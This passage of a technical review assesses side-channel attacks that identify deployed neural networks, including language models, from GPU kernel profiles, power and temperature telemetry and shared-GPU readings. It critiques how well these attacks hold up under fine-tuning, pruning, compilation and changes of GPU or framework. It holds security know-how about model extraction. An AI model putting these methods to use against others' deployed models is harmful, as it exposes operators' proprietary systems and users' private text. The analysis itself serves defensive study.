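Several of the pairs that the classifier confused have similar response times, such as two MobileNets that take 7.44 and 8.06 milliseconds on the TX2. This suggests that the frequency trace is largely an indirect measurement of response time. The attacker already receives the answers and could time them directly, but Malan and colleagues don't compare their method with this simpler one. The frequency trace might be the better signal where network delays make timing unreliable.

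### Power draw on a desktop GPU

In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) consider a customer who buys a program, runs it on their own computer and wants to know which network it contains. They ran pretrained image networks on an RTX 2060 in a Windows desktop and used GPU-Z, a free monitoring tool, to record six power readings up to 100 times a second. These included readings for the whole board, the GPU chip and its memory. They computed statistics from the readings for each image, such as the variance and the position of the lowest value, and used 70% of these records for training.

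A random forest picked the correct network out of ten with 82.81% accuracy on a set of 100 varied images and 73.57% on 100 pictures of cats and dogs. With 32 variants to choose from, many of them closely related, it was right 64.17% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. A classifier trained on one network from each of seven families assigned variants to the right family 42% of the time.

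Arefin and Serwadda suggest that varied images produce more varied power patterns, which help the classifier to generalise. Image content can affect power slightly. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that processing different numbers can change a chip's power draw even when the instructions are the same. A difference between recording sessions would also explain the result. Arefin and Serwadda restarted the monitoring tool between networks and then divided the images at random, so the split could hide such a difference, as in InferNet's test.

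The 64.17% result also suggests that the order of the readings may not matter much. InferNet scored nearly as well (61.3%) using averaged readings and almost twice as many candidates, although it used a different GPU and included readings other than power.

The attacker in this scenario has the program and could probably get a better answer by running a kernel profiler instead of reading power. Power readings are more useful to an observer who can't start the victim's program.

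### Transformers from power and temperature

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer of this kind, a tenant on a shared cloud GPU. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, lets users read the card's power and temperature without root access. The targets are transformers that translate text and transformers that classify images.

A translation model of this type has an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, and a decoder, which produces the output one token at a time. On a laptop GPU, Chaudhuri and colleagues saw power rise to 6 watts while a small model's encoder ran and to 20 watts during decoding, in a pattern like a staircase. Models with more layers produced more steps. A convolutional network on the same card drew a steady 27.5 watts with no visible pattern.

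For the main experiments, they moved to an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card, and ran each model continuously for 120 seconds. They sampled power and temperature seven times a second, for about 840 readings of each. That sampling rate is too slow to show individual layers in a fast model, so the classifier probably relies on how much power the model draws and how quickly the card heats up. They collected 100 traces per model and trained a small convolutional network on 80% of them.

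The classifier first assigns a model to a group and then identifies the member:

| Task | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group, eight language models | 89% | 95% |
| Group, eight vision models | 84.75% | 91.25% |
| Member within a group | 100% | 100% |

The averages are fairer figures than the best accuracies quoted in the paper's introduction. Half of the language models belong to the T5 group, so a classifier that always predicted "T5" would be right 50% of the time.

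The groups mostly correspond to publishers rather than architectures. For example, Google's ViT-base and Meta's DeiT-base are in different groups, although both have 12 layers, 12 attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) and a width of 768. A classifier that couldn't distinguish these two models and had to guess between them would misidentify one in eight vision traces, which could account for most of the 15.25% average error.

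The second step tells known models apart, although Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it as extracting the number of attention heads or layers. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads and also differ in overall size. A classifier can therefore separate them by total power and assign each the right number of heads without measuring anything specific to attention. The 100% result isn't evidence that it could count the heads of an unfamiliar transformer.

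When matrix multiplications ran on the GPU at the same time, the average group accuracy was still 89.25%. Accuracy within groups fell further, to 92% for Meta's language models and 87% for T5.

The temperature readings depend on the card starting each trace at the same temperature, which may not happen on a busy server. Chaudhuri and colleagues let the card cool to 28°C before each trace. They argue that an attacker wouldn't need to do this because a real service runs the same model continuously. But a card in continuous use is already warm, and its temperature then depends on the room and nearby workloads as well as the model. Patwari and colleagues discarded temperature for a similar reason.

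Chaudhuri and colleagues also used the recovered architectures to build adversarial examples against two vision transformers, with an average success rate of about 93%. They report no comparison with substitute models of the wrong architecture, so it is unclear how much the leak helped.

### Whole-device readings across GPU partitions

A card's power sensor measures the whole card even when an operator partitions it with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Chaudhuri and colleagues base their threat model on this, placing the victim in one partition and the attacker in another. Their experiments used an A40, which isn't on NVIDIA's list of cards that support MIG, so they are weak evidence for that case.

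*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* provides more direct evidence. The attacker reads the card's total power while the victim runs in a MIG partition, without needing a partition or a program on the GPU. The goal is to recover private content held by a known model, not to identify the architecture. But the paper also describes an earlier attack, Veiled Pathways, in which an attacker in another partition identified the victim's language model from NVML's figure for traffic on the PCIe connection the partitions share.

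An operator who uses MIG to separate tenants should therefore also check which NVML readings each tenant can get. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry in security-sensitive settings such as MIG and confidential computing. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose a milder rule that would let ordinary users see only key metrics such as load and memory use. On a Jetson, this rule would still expose the same readings that gave 99%. On a partitioned GPU, it could work if each tenant saw these figures only for their own partition.

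## Fine-tuned, pruned, compiled and unseen models

In InferNet's main test, every victim is an exact copy of a candidate, but companies often change a public network before they deploy it. They may train it on their own categories, remove part of it, or run it through a compiler that rewrites its code for speed. Training alone changes only the weights, so the profile should barely change. Some of the other changes affect the profile only slightly more, but a compiler can replace almost every line of it.

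### A new output layer

Most public image networks come pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and have 1,000 outputs, one for each class. A developer who needs only ten classes replaces the last layer with a ten-output one and trains the network further. In ResNet50, this reduces the last layer from about 2 million multiply-adds to about 20,000, while the whole network needs 3.8 billion.

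Anwar and colleagues tested this change on the 56 PyTorch image networks. They trained the classifiers on profiles of the 1,000-class versions and tested them on profiles of versions retrained for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, using the 3 or 25 highest-ranked features or all 450:

| Classifier | Top 3 | Top 25 | All 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
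| K nearest neighbours | 100 | 100 | 85.9 |
| Nearest centroid | 100 | 100 | 81.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 94.3 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Neural network | 18.9 | 95.2 | 61.4 |
| Logistic regression | 40.5 | 100 | 58.7 |
| AdaBoost | 17.6 | 35.4 | 26.3 |

With all 450 features, the neural network clearly overfit, scoring 100% on its training profiles and 61.4% on the retrained networks. Repeated profiles of one network are nearly identical, so many features separate the 56 networks in the training data. Some of these features reflect the old output layer or the conditions of the profiling session, and training does not penalize the classifier for using them. The neural network and logistic regression add up all 450 features, so many small shifts can together change the answer. In a random forest, each tree compares a limited number of features with thresholds, so a shift in a few features affects only some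 of the trees.

The pipeline's handling of missing lines could make the shifts larger. If cuBLAS uses a different kernel for the smaller output layer, the old kernel's line may disappear from the profile. The pipeline then fills that line's columns with averages, so a tiny layer can change several features by a large amount.

Anwar and colleagues attribute the drop to classifiers that rely on memory operations as well as other kernels. This contradicts their description of the 450 features, which are supposed to exclude memory operations. The number is also odd, because the kernel group in the main test had only 447 features, including memory copies. Some API calls may have been included by mistake, as one was among the five highest-ranked features, and their irregular times would encourage overfitting.

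The ten-class profiles also come from a separate round of profiling, so it's unclear how much of the drop the output layer caused. Profiling the 1,000-class networks again in the same round would have settled this. The image size probably stayed the same, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32×32 pixels, because one of the 56 networks is InceptionV3, which can't process images that small. Patwari and colleagues had to leave it out of a similar test for that reason.

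Patwari and colleagues tested their architecture-family classifier on the Jetson Nano. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 71.7% on networks retrained for CIFAR-10. These networks also received 32×32 images, which have 49 times fewer pixels than the usual 224×224, so the changed output layer is probably not the main cause of the drop.

About half of the drop comes from AlexNet, which the classifier never recognised in this test. Without InceptionV3, seven families remained. If each supplied an equal share of the traces, the accuracy on the other six was

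71.7% ÷ (6/7) ≈ 84%.

This also explains why the classifier did better (82.4%) on retrained variants, even though none were in its training data. That second test set contains no AlexNet.

An attacker can prepare for both changes. Patwari and colleagues point out that someone who can query the model may learn its output labels and image size, and can then collect training data with the same settings. A new output layer is therefore poor protection for a public network. Anwar and colleagues call kernel features reliable "regardless of changes to the model architecture", but they tested only changes to the number of outputs. Adding layers in the middle of a network, or attaching an object detector to it, changes much more of the profile.

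### Pruning

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to a network's answers. Anwar and colleagues set half the weights of their CIFAR-10 networks to zero, choosing individual weights by size, and fine-tuned the networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). They tested whether classifiers trained on 25 features from the unpruned, 1,000-class versions could identify the pruned networks. Random forest and naive Bayes still identified every network. Nearest centroid reached 97.5% accuracy, K nearest neighbours 96.8%, logistic regression 94.2% and the neural network classifier 81.3%.

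Zeroing individual weights is a weak test because it leaves the shape of every layer unchanged. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters of 3×3 has 36,864 weights. If half of them are zero, the weights still form a 64×576 matrix, and an ordinary kernel multiplies by the zeros like any other number, so the GPU launches the same kernels and does the same amount of arithmetic.

Developers can also remove whole channels. If they halve the channels throughout the network, the same layer has 32 input channels and 32 filters. Its matrix shrinks to 32×288, and it needs a quarter of the multiply-adds. cuDNN may then choose a different kernel for it.

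InferNet's main test gives indirect evidence that pruning channels would affect its predictions. The candidates include four MnasNets and four ShuffleNets, and within each family the models have the same layers but different numbers of channels. The random forest distinguished all of them, so the profile depends on the number of channels. A MnasNet1.0 with a quarter of its channels removed might well be classified as MnasNet0.75.

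A developer can also use special kernels that skip the zeros, which would put new kernel names in the profile. The kind of pruning that Anwar and colleagues tested doesn't make the network faster with ordinary kernels. Developers who prune for speed would use one of the other two methods, which the experiment didn't include.

It is less clear why pruning lowered any of the scores. With the same 25 features, K nearest neighbours had been 100% accurate on the unpruned ten-class networks, and the neural network 95.2%. The drop could come from a new profiling session, or from PyTorch's pruning tool if Anwar and colleagues used it. Until a developer makes the pruning permanent, this tool keeps the full weights and multiplies them by a mask of ones and zeros before each run. This would add a small multiplication for every pruned layer, and the fourth-ranked feature counts calls to a kernel for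 such element-by-element operations.

Small differences between these scores mean little. The paper reports a top-5 accuracy of 96.9% for nearest centroid, which is lower than its top-1 accuracy. This is impossible for a single set of predictions, because a correct first guess is also among the first five.

### Variants missing from the training data

Some deployed networks belong to a familiar family but have a depth or width that the attacker never profiled. Patwari and colleagues tested their family classifier on such networks:

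| Family | Variants in training | Variants only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG11, VGG19 | VGG13, VGG16 |
| ResNet | ResNet18, 50, 152 | ResNet34, 101 |
| DenseNet | DenseNet121, 201 | DenseNet161, 169 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The classifier assigned 87.2% of the 500 test traces to the right family when it used all readings. With memory and CPU load but not GPU load, it got 89.8% right, but this figure is slightly inflated because it was the best of several combinations tried on the same test traces. When Patwari and colleagues repeated the procedure on two other Jetson boards, accuracy on unseen variants was 79.8% on the Xavier NX and 95.6% on the TX2.

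GPU load alone was less reliable, at 79% on the NX and 60.6% on the TX2. This matters for servers, where the main-memory curve that helped so much on the Jetsons is less likely to be available.

Most of the unseen variants lie between two training variants in depth, as VGG13 and VGG16 do between VGG11 and VGG19. The 87.2% therefore mainly measures how well the classifier recognizes intermediate depths within a known family. A company's custom network may be well outside the range of the training data, or outside all eight families.

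A family classifier can label ResNet34 correctly without training on it, because "ResNet" is one of its classes. InferNet's classes are individual variants, so its top-1 and top-5 accuracy on ResNet34 are both zero if ResNet34 isn't among them. At best, InferNet would predict a close relative such as ResNet18, and the attacker could infer the family from that. Anwar and colleagues report family accuracy in several tests but never remove a variant from the training data.

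A person who reads the profile could sometimes do better than the classifier. A ResNet built from ResNet50's type of block has one opening convolution, three in each block and four on shortcuts. With *B* blocks, it therefore has

3*B* + 5

convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation. ResNet50 has 16 blocks and 53 convolutions, and ResNet101 has 33 blocks and 104. If a profile showed 80 batch normalisations per inference, the network would have (80 − 5) ÷ 3 = 25 blocks, a depth that isn't on InferNet's list. The reader would need another reason to suspect a ResNet, and the count wouldn't show how the blocks divide among the four stages.

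### Compiled networks

PyTorch normally runs a network one operation at a time and takes most of the heavy kernels from libraries. A neural-network compiler, such as Apache TVM, analyzes the whole network in advance and generates a new program. This program produces the same outputs apart from rounding, but it can launch quite different kernels.

Anwar and colleagues write that InferNet can fully recover an architecture after "extensive optimizations", but they report results for only one optimisation, pruning. Neither InferNet nor EZClone was tested on compiled networks, so the effect of compilation on an aggregate profile has to be inferred from what compilers do.

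One common step is operator fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Batch normalisation is especially easy to combine with the convolution before it. In a deployed network, it only shifts and scales each channel by fixed amounts:

y = γ(Wz − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)Wz + (β − γμ/σ),

where z is the input, W the filters, and γ, μ, σ and β are constants from training. A compiler can multiply the filters by γ/σ in advance and add the last term as a constant. The separate normalisation then disappears, and the same kernel can usually apply ReLU before it writes out the result.

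GoogLeNet has 57 convolutions, each followed by a batch normalisation and a ReLU. On the T4, it made 237 launch requests per inference. If each normalisation and each ReLU took one launch, fusing them into the convolutions would remove 114 launches and leave 123. The profile would also lose the line showing 57 batch normalisations per inference, the clearest sign of GoogLeNet's depth.

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. InferNet's two highest-ranked features both come from `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, a kernel that multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers (the "s" stands for single precision). A quantised network would use other kernels for the same multiplications. Its weights would also take up less space when copied to the GPU. RoBERTa-large's embedding table, for example, would shrink from 206 megabytes to about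 51.

Some compilers also generate their own kernels instead of calling a library. InferNet's classifier has no columns for these new kernels, and the pipeline fills the columns of the absent ones with averages. If a compiler replaced every kernel, all compiled victims would have the same values in these columns, and a classifier using only kernel features would make the same prediction for each of them.

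The profile itself could still be very informative. TVM typically names each generated kernel after the operations that kernel combines, such as a convolution, an addition and a ReLU, and generates separate kernels for layers of different shapes. In the uncompiled GoogLeNet, 3×3 convolutions of 18 different shapes apparently shared one Winograd kernel. The profile of a compiled version could list many of these shapes as separate kernels, with a count for each. A developer who compiles a network to hide its architecture should therefore check the kernel names afterwards.

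CUDA graphs mainly affect the API part of the profile. A program records a sequence of kernel launches once and replays it with a single request, so GoogLeNet's 237 requests per inference could become one. The kernels still run on the GPU, but whether they appear individually depends on the profiler. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems can record a graph as one item or as separate kernels.

Researchers have tested attacks on compiled networks using other side channels. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks fail on networks whose operators TVM has fused. Their attack first learns how TVM combines layers and predicts which operations a GPU trace contains. A second model then predicts the layer sequence from the order of events. They report better results than earlier methods on both convolutional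 and recurrent networks. The second step needs a time-series trace. The first estimates the mix of operations, which is closer to what an aggregate profile contains, but Sun and colleagues used traces for both steps.

In *Compilation as a Defense* (2023), Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues measured how much protection TVM offers by itself. TVM's tuning step, which searches for a faster way to arrange the computation, reduced the effectiveness of side-channel attacks by up to 43% in relative terms. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on phones and other devices, also describes layer fusion in TVM as an obstacle to traditional extraction methods, but in the context of reverse engineering the program itself.

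An attacker who expects the victim's model to be compiled can compile the candidate models too. Preparing InferNet's 67 distinct architectures with each of two compilers and without one, in three number formats, would produce 67 × 9 = 603 versions. Profiling each version once, at 45 to 120 seconds per profile, would take about 7.5 to 20 hours, plus the time for compiling. Matching the victim's compiler version and settings is harder. TVM's tuning can also produce different kernels from one compilation to the next, so one profile per version might not be enough.

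### Language models in service

InferNet's ten language models are RoBERTa and XLM-R in PyTorch, each in a base and a large size, and BERT, ALBERT, XLM-RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and Gemma in TensorFlow. Only the four PyTorch models clearly have published accuracies, and they process a whole text in one pass without generating any. The tests with new output layers and pruned weights used only image networks.

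A chat service generates text, usually for many users at once. Neither EZClone nor InferNet has results for a model running in serving software, so the software's effects on an aggregate profile have to be inferred.

*PAGE404* (2026), a paper on attacks between programs on one GPU, describes two phases of generation. In the prefill phase, the model processes the prompt in large parallel matrix multiplications. In the decoding phase, it produces one token per step. At each step, the GPU rereads the weights and reads the KV cache, a growing store of intermediate results for the earlier tokens.

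Call counts therefore depend on the length of the answers. Suppose a 32-layer model launches one attention kernel per layer and makes 200 passes, one for the prompt and 199 for further tokens. The profile would show 32 × 200 = 6,400 attention calls. A 16-layer model that makes 400 passes would show the same number. InferNet's classifiers use totals from exactly ten inferences, so they would be of little use here without correction.

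The correction may be easy. Serving software chooses the next token once per pass. If a recognisable kernel does this, it would appear 200 times in the first model's profile, and dividing 6,400 by 200 gives 32, the number of layers. The same method gives 16 for the other model. This should work even on live traffic, as long as the attacker can recognise both kernels and finds all the lines that belong to attention.

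Batching makes such lines harder to find. Serving software commonly combines requests from several users in one pass and lets requests join or leave between passes. The matrix sizes therefore keep changing, and the library may switch between kernels, which spreads the calls for a single layer over several lines. Average times depend on the number of users and the length of their texts as well as on the architecture. Profiles of single, unbatched inputs lack this variation, so they are a poor basis for interpreting profiles of batched serving.

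Older code computes attention with two matrix multiplications and a step between them that turns scores into proportions. Newer code often uses fused attention, which does all of this in one kernel. This hides the individual steps but makes attention operations easy to count. In some implementations, the kernel's name also contains the width of an attention head, but this narrows the list of candidates only slightly because many models use the same width.

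Large models often run on several GPUs. If each GPU holds some of the layers, the profile of one GPU looks like that of a shallower model: with 32 layers on four GPUs, each profile would show only eight. If the GPUs instead split every layer, each one multiplies smaller matrices and the model looks narrower than it is. The GPUs then have to combine their results, typically twice per layer, so the number of communication kernels would reveal the depth. An attacker would need to know how the operator divided the model, or profile all the GPUs.

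Even a perfect profile may not separate the models an attacker cares about, because many open language models share nearly the same design. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, and Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, both have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an inner width of 14,336 in the small network within each layer. But the first version of Mistral has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, while Llama has 128,256. The last layer computes a score for every entry, so Llama's does about four times as much work, and the difference could be visible in the measured times.

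Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have the same architecture, so a profile can at most identify the public model they came from. That may be enough for an attacker who wants similar weights to start from. If a developer keeps the fine-tuned part as small extra matrices beside the original weights, these would add their own multiplications to the profile.

Other recent attacks start from a known model. In one experiment, the *PAGE404* attacker already knows which language model is running and estimates the length of prompts and answers from traces of 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B. *SparLeak* (2026) describes an attack that uses offline profiling to infer properties of a user's prompt and reconstruct generated tokens. Identifying the architecture may therefore matter to operators of language models mainly because it helps attackers prepare attacks on users' text.

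*PAGE404* also reports close to 95% success in identifying which GPU kernel a victim is running. If a neighbour could do this repeatedly on a live service, they could count kernels without a profiler. They would still have to account for batching, splitting and near-identical designs to name the model.

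## Accuracy on a different GPU or framework

A profile depends on the GPU and the software as well as on the model. An attacker who trained a classifier on PyTorch profiles from a Tesla T4 may meet a victim that runs on another card, or one written in TensorFlow. When researchers report that an attack generalises to such cases, they can mean any of these claims:

| Claim | The attacker trains on | The victim runs on |
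|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Profiles from a T4 | A different card, which the attacker never profiled |
| Retraining | New profiles from that different card | The same card |
| Coverage | Profiles from both cards together | Either card |

Retraining and coverage both require the attacker to first profile every candidate model in the victim's environment, so only transfer would work in an environment the attacker has never profiled.

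### From one GPU to another

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues say transfer might appeal to an attacker who doesn't have easy access to the victim's type of GPU, or who wants to limit their time on the victim's machine because the longer they spend there, the more likely someone is to notice.

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer between the Tesla T4 and the Quadro RTX 8000. They trained on profiles of the 1,000-class image networks from one card, using the 25 highest-ranked kernel features, and tested on the ten-class versions from the other. These are the accuracies in per cent:

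| Classifier | Top-1, Quadro to T4 | Top-1, T4 to Quadro | Top-5, Quadro to T4 | Top-5, T4 to Quadro | Family, Quadro to T4 | Family, T4 to Quadro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 71.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| Random forest | 42.5 | 45.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 59.7 |
| Nearest centroid | 35.6 | 28.3 | 42.0 | 28.5 | 76.3 | 50.5 |
| K nearest neighbours | 35.2 | 28.1 | 42.5 | 26.8 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
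| Logistic regression | 34.1 | 28.5 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 78.5 | 48.1 |
| Neural network | 10.7 | 12.0 | 28.3 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| AdaBoost | 6.2 | 34.1 | 28.5 | 62.8 | 26.1 | 65.2 |

The test changes the output layer as well as the GPU, but the output layer can't explain much of the drop. With the same 25 features on a single GPU, the first five classifiers in the table had all identified the ten-class networks without error.

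The "75% across GPUs" in the paper's list of key results is the score for naive Bayes, the best of seven classifiers in the better of two transfer directions. An attacker wouldn't know in advance to pick naive Bayes. The natural choice would be the random forest, which did at least as well in every test on a single GPU but misidentifies the network more than half the time on the other card. To find out that naive Bayes transfers better, the attacker would need labelled profiles from the victim's type of card, and they could use those to retrain.

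Anwar and colleagues don't explain why naive Bayes does so much better. One possible reason is that the usual version of this classifier gives more weight to features that vary little between runs of the same network. Call counts hardly vary between runs, and they may stay the same on another GPU while the times change. This would also fit naive Bayes's 99.6% accuracy on API calls in the main test, where irregular waiting times reduced the accuracy of most of the other classifiers.

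The top-5 scores also depend on the type of classifier. By default, scikit-learn's K nearest neighbours takes votes from the five most similar training profiles. Repeated profiles of a network are nearly identical, so all five votes often go to one candidate, which leaves the other four places on the list close to arbitrary. The votes in a random forest are more spread out, which makes its list of five more useful, but the list still contains the right network only about as often as naive Bayes's top prediction is correct.

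The 2023 version of the experiment had 36 networks, and every accuracy in its table is a multiple of 1/36. Naive Bayes, for example, got 26 of 36 right in one direction and 27 in the other. Extra profiles of the same network evidently added little, so the useful sample size is about 36. If these networks were a random sample of architectures, 27 correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy between about 59% and 86%.

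### What changed in GoogLeNet's profile

The GoogLeNet profiles from the two papers show how a change of card and software affects individual features. Both list a Winograd convolution kernel with 190 calls in ten inferences. Calls averaged 28.97 microseconds on the Quadro and 73.36 on the T4, about 2.5 times as long. The highest processor clock recorded was 1,395 MHz on the Quadro and 585 MHz on the T4, a ratio of 2.4, so clock speed could account for most of the difference.

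A classifier that relies on total times could easily mistake a network on a slower card for a larger network. ResNet101 needs twice as many multiply-adds as ResNet50, so a ResNet50 on a card half as fast could have roughly the times that the attacker recorded for ResNet101. The classifier would then predict the right family but the wrong variant, which may be why family accuracy held up better than top-1 accuracy for most of the classifiers.

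O'Brien Weiss and colleagues suggest that if the candidate set held only one architecture per family, top-1 accuracy would equal the current family accuracy. This is optimistic, because family accuracy counts a ResNet50 mistaken for ResNet101 as correct. If ResNet101 weren't a candidate, the classifier might mistake the ResNet50 for a DenseNet.

Dividing all the times by a single factor wouldn't fix the problem. Convolutions were much faster on the Quadro, but copies to the GPU took longer (an average of 13.84 microseconds, versus 10.96 on the T4). Kernels also differ in what limits their speed. Jha and colleagues found that waiting for memory caused 54.4% of the stalls in one matrix multiplication kernel on a P100, an older NVIDIA card. Faster memory would speed up that kernel far more than one limited by arithmetic.

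Scaling the features could hide these differences in an experiment. If Anwar and colleagues rescaled each card's profiles separately, so that every feature ran from 0 to 1 on each card, a kernel that was uniformly 2.5 times slower on one card would look the same on both. A real attacker with a single victim profile couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know the range of values on the victim's card. The paper doesn't say how the test profiles were scaled in this experiment. If they were scaled using the test card's own range, the transfer results are too favourable.

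Even a kernel's name can change between GPUs. The Winograd kernel is `volta_scudnn_winograd_128x128_ld` on the Quadro, but its name on the T4 starts with an extra `cudnn_infer_`, probably because the T4 has newer software. A classifier that treats each exact name as a separate column would count these as different kernels unless the attacker cleaned up the names first.

In the 2023 experiment, all 25 selected features were present on both cards, even though the Quadro ran CUDA 10.2 and the T4 ran CUDA 11.2. But a kernel that appears in both sets of profiles can be used for different layers on each card. For at least some GoogLeNet convolutions, the T4 used a matrix kernel where the Quadro apparently used another kernel. Because the CUDA version and the card changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the accuracy loss came from hardware.

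### GPUs of other generations

The T4 is a data-centre card and the RTX 8000 a workstation card, but both belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the aggregate profile is a "hardware-agnostic side-channel within an architectural generation". That claim is too strong, because they tested only two cards and six of the seven classifiers got fewer than half the networks right. They acknowledge that the drop in accuracy calls for more tuning or more training data.

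Neither paper tests a card from another generation, where the kernels themselves are more likely to change. *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training* (2021) describes Habitat, a tool that measures a training step on one GPU and predicts how long it would take on another. Many operations run the same kernels on every GPU, so Habitat scales their times with a formula. It uses small pre-trained neural networks for convolutions and recurrent layers, which run different kernels on different GPUs because cuDNN and cuBLAS include kernels written for particular generations. An attacker therefore has the least reason to expect the same kernels for convolutions, which account for most of the computation in most of InferNet's candidate networks.

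Some kernels carry over from one GPU generation to the next. The two Turing cards run many kernels with "volta" in their names, a reference to the previous generation. Jha and colleagues studied a matrix-vector kernel called Gemv2T on a P100, which is two generations older than Turing, and the kernel appears under a similar name in InferNet's profile of InceptionV3.

On Ampere, the generation after Turing, the names of single-precision matrix kernels typically begin with `ampere_sgemm`, so an Ampere profile would probably lack InferNet's two highest-ranked features, which both describe a `volta_sgemm` kernel. An attacker could recover some matches by removing the generation from the name. That wouldn't help with convolutions, because PyTorch by default lets Ampere and later cards compute them in TF32, a lower-precision format that Turing doesn't support and that needs different kernels.

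A test on recent cards would also need one of the newer Nsight profilers, which NVIDIA says still provide kernel statistics. Habitat's predictions might help an attacker estimate a candidate's times on a card they don't have, but they cover whole operations in training and don't include the kernel names and counts that InferNet uses.

### From PyTorch to TensorFlow and back

Anwar and colleagues also trained on profiles from one framework and tested on the other, with 24 image networks. One of these, InceptionResNetV2, isn't on the PyTorch list, so top-1 accuracy when training on PyTorch and testing on TensorFlow could be at most 23 out of 24, or 95.8%.

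| Classifier | PyTorch to TensorFlow: top-1 | Family | TensorFlow to PyTorch: top-1 | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 58.2 | 80.0 | 64.1 | 78.3 |
| Random forest | 51.6 | 91.0 | 41.1 | 66.9 |
| K nearest neighbours | 43.5 | 82.7 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| Nearest centroid | 32.8 | 70.1 | 26.8 | 48.9 |
| Logistic regression | 26.1 | 67.4 | 20.8 | 41.3 |
| AdaBoost | 14.1 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 51.7 |
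| Neural network | 9.3 | 27.6 | 11.2 | 29.4 |

Eight of the 24 networks are EfficientNets, so a classifier that always predicted "EfficientNet" would get the family right 33% of the time. That is a higher baseline than random guessing, and the family scores should be compared with it. The neural network scores below it in both directions. The random forest beats it, with 91.0% in one direction and 66.9% in the other.

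Anwar and colleagues argue that knowing the family narrows the attacker's search from thousands of possible architectures to a handful. This test included only 24 candidates, so knowing the family narrows the search from 24 to between two and eight, and the classifier never had to rule out the thousands of others.

They attribute the loss of accuracy to the kernels, which are "largely disjoint" between the frameworks. PyTorch and TensorFlow both use cuDNN and cuBLAS for heavy work, but they can request different methods for the same layer. By default, PyTorch stores all the values of one image channel together, while TensorFlow stores all the channels of one pixel together, which can lead to different convolution kernels. Each framework also has its own code for simpler operations. InferNet's fourth-ranked feature counts calls to a kernel from `at::native`, a part of PyTorch, so that kernel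 can't occur in a TensorFlow profile.

The frameworks' kernels must still overlap considerably. If they shared none, a classifier trained on PyTorch profiles would predict the same architecture for all 24 networks, as it would for fully compiled ones, and would be right about 4% of the time. Naive Bayes reached 58.2%, so the shared kernels must provide a good deal of information about the architecture. The paper doesn't list them, but they may well include cuBLAS matrix kernels, which both frameworks can call.

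The networks can also differ between frameworks. TorchVision's ResNet50 shrinks the image in the 3×3 convolution of certain blocks, while the TensorFlow version does so in the 1×1 convolution before it. The two versions have the same name and number of layers, but some corresponding layers work on images of different sizes.

### Training on both frameworks

Anwar and colleagues combined PyTorch and TensorFlow profiles in one training set to make up for the poor transfer. The random forest and naive Bayes then classified every test profile correctly. K nearest neighbours reached 96.5% accuracy, nearest centroid 95.7%, logistic regression 93.1%, the neural network 84.4% and AdaBoost 32.8%.

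Their result shows only that mixed training works for the frameworks in the training data, although they conclude that it ensures generalisation across frameworks. A decision tree can first check whether any `at::native` kernels are present, which separates PyTorch from TensorFlow, and then compare the profile with candidates from the right framework. A classifier that does this has learned a separate lookup table for each framework. The result gives no evidence that training on PyTorch and TensorFlow would help with JAX or ONNX Runtime, two other ways to run a network.

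To test generalisation, researchers would train a classifier on several frameworks and test it on one they had left out. With only two frameworks, this is the same as the transfer test, where the best classifier got 58% to 64%. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had already proposed trying ONNX and TensorFlow Lite.

Anwar and colleagues answer that the attacker needs to build the mixed dataset only once, because a new framework is unlikely to displace the two main ones. They may be right about the frameworks, but a new release of PyTorch, CUDA or cuDNN can rename or replace kernels, so the dataset would need regular updates.

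The mixed experiment also combined profiles only across frameworks. Anwar and colleagues write more broadly that varied training data can improve prediction across environments, but they report no classifier trained on both GPUs. Combining the T4 and Quadro profiles would probably work well for those two cards, for the same reason that combining profiles from two frameworks worked.

### Top-5 scores below top-1 scores

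In the pruning test, nearest centroid had a top-5 accuracy below its top-1 accuracy, which a single set of predictions can't produce. The same thing happens three times in the transfer experiments:

| Test | Classifier | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 to Quadro | K nearest neighbours | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| T4 to Quadro | Naive Bayes | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| TensorFlow to PyTorch | K nearest neighbours | 36.7 | 36.3 |

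The random forest in the pruning test is a second case where top-1 accuracy (100%) is higher than top-5 (99.9%). The two scores in each pair must come from different predictions, unless someone miscalculated or miscopied them. Averages over separate training runs would explain the scores without an error, but the paper doesn't mention any.

The largest gap is 1.3 percentage points, so the anomaly doesn't undermine the main finding that accuracy falls from about 100% to at most 75% on another GPU. But it means we can't draw conclusions from differences of a point or two between classifiers, such as the 0.2 points between nearest centroid and K nearest neighbours.

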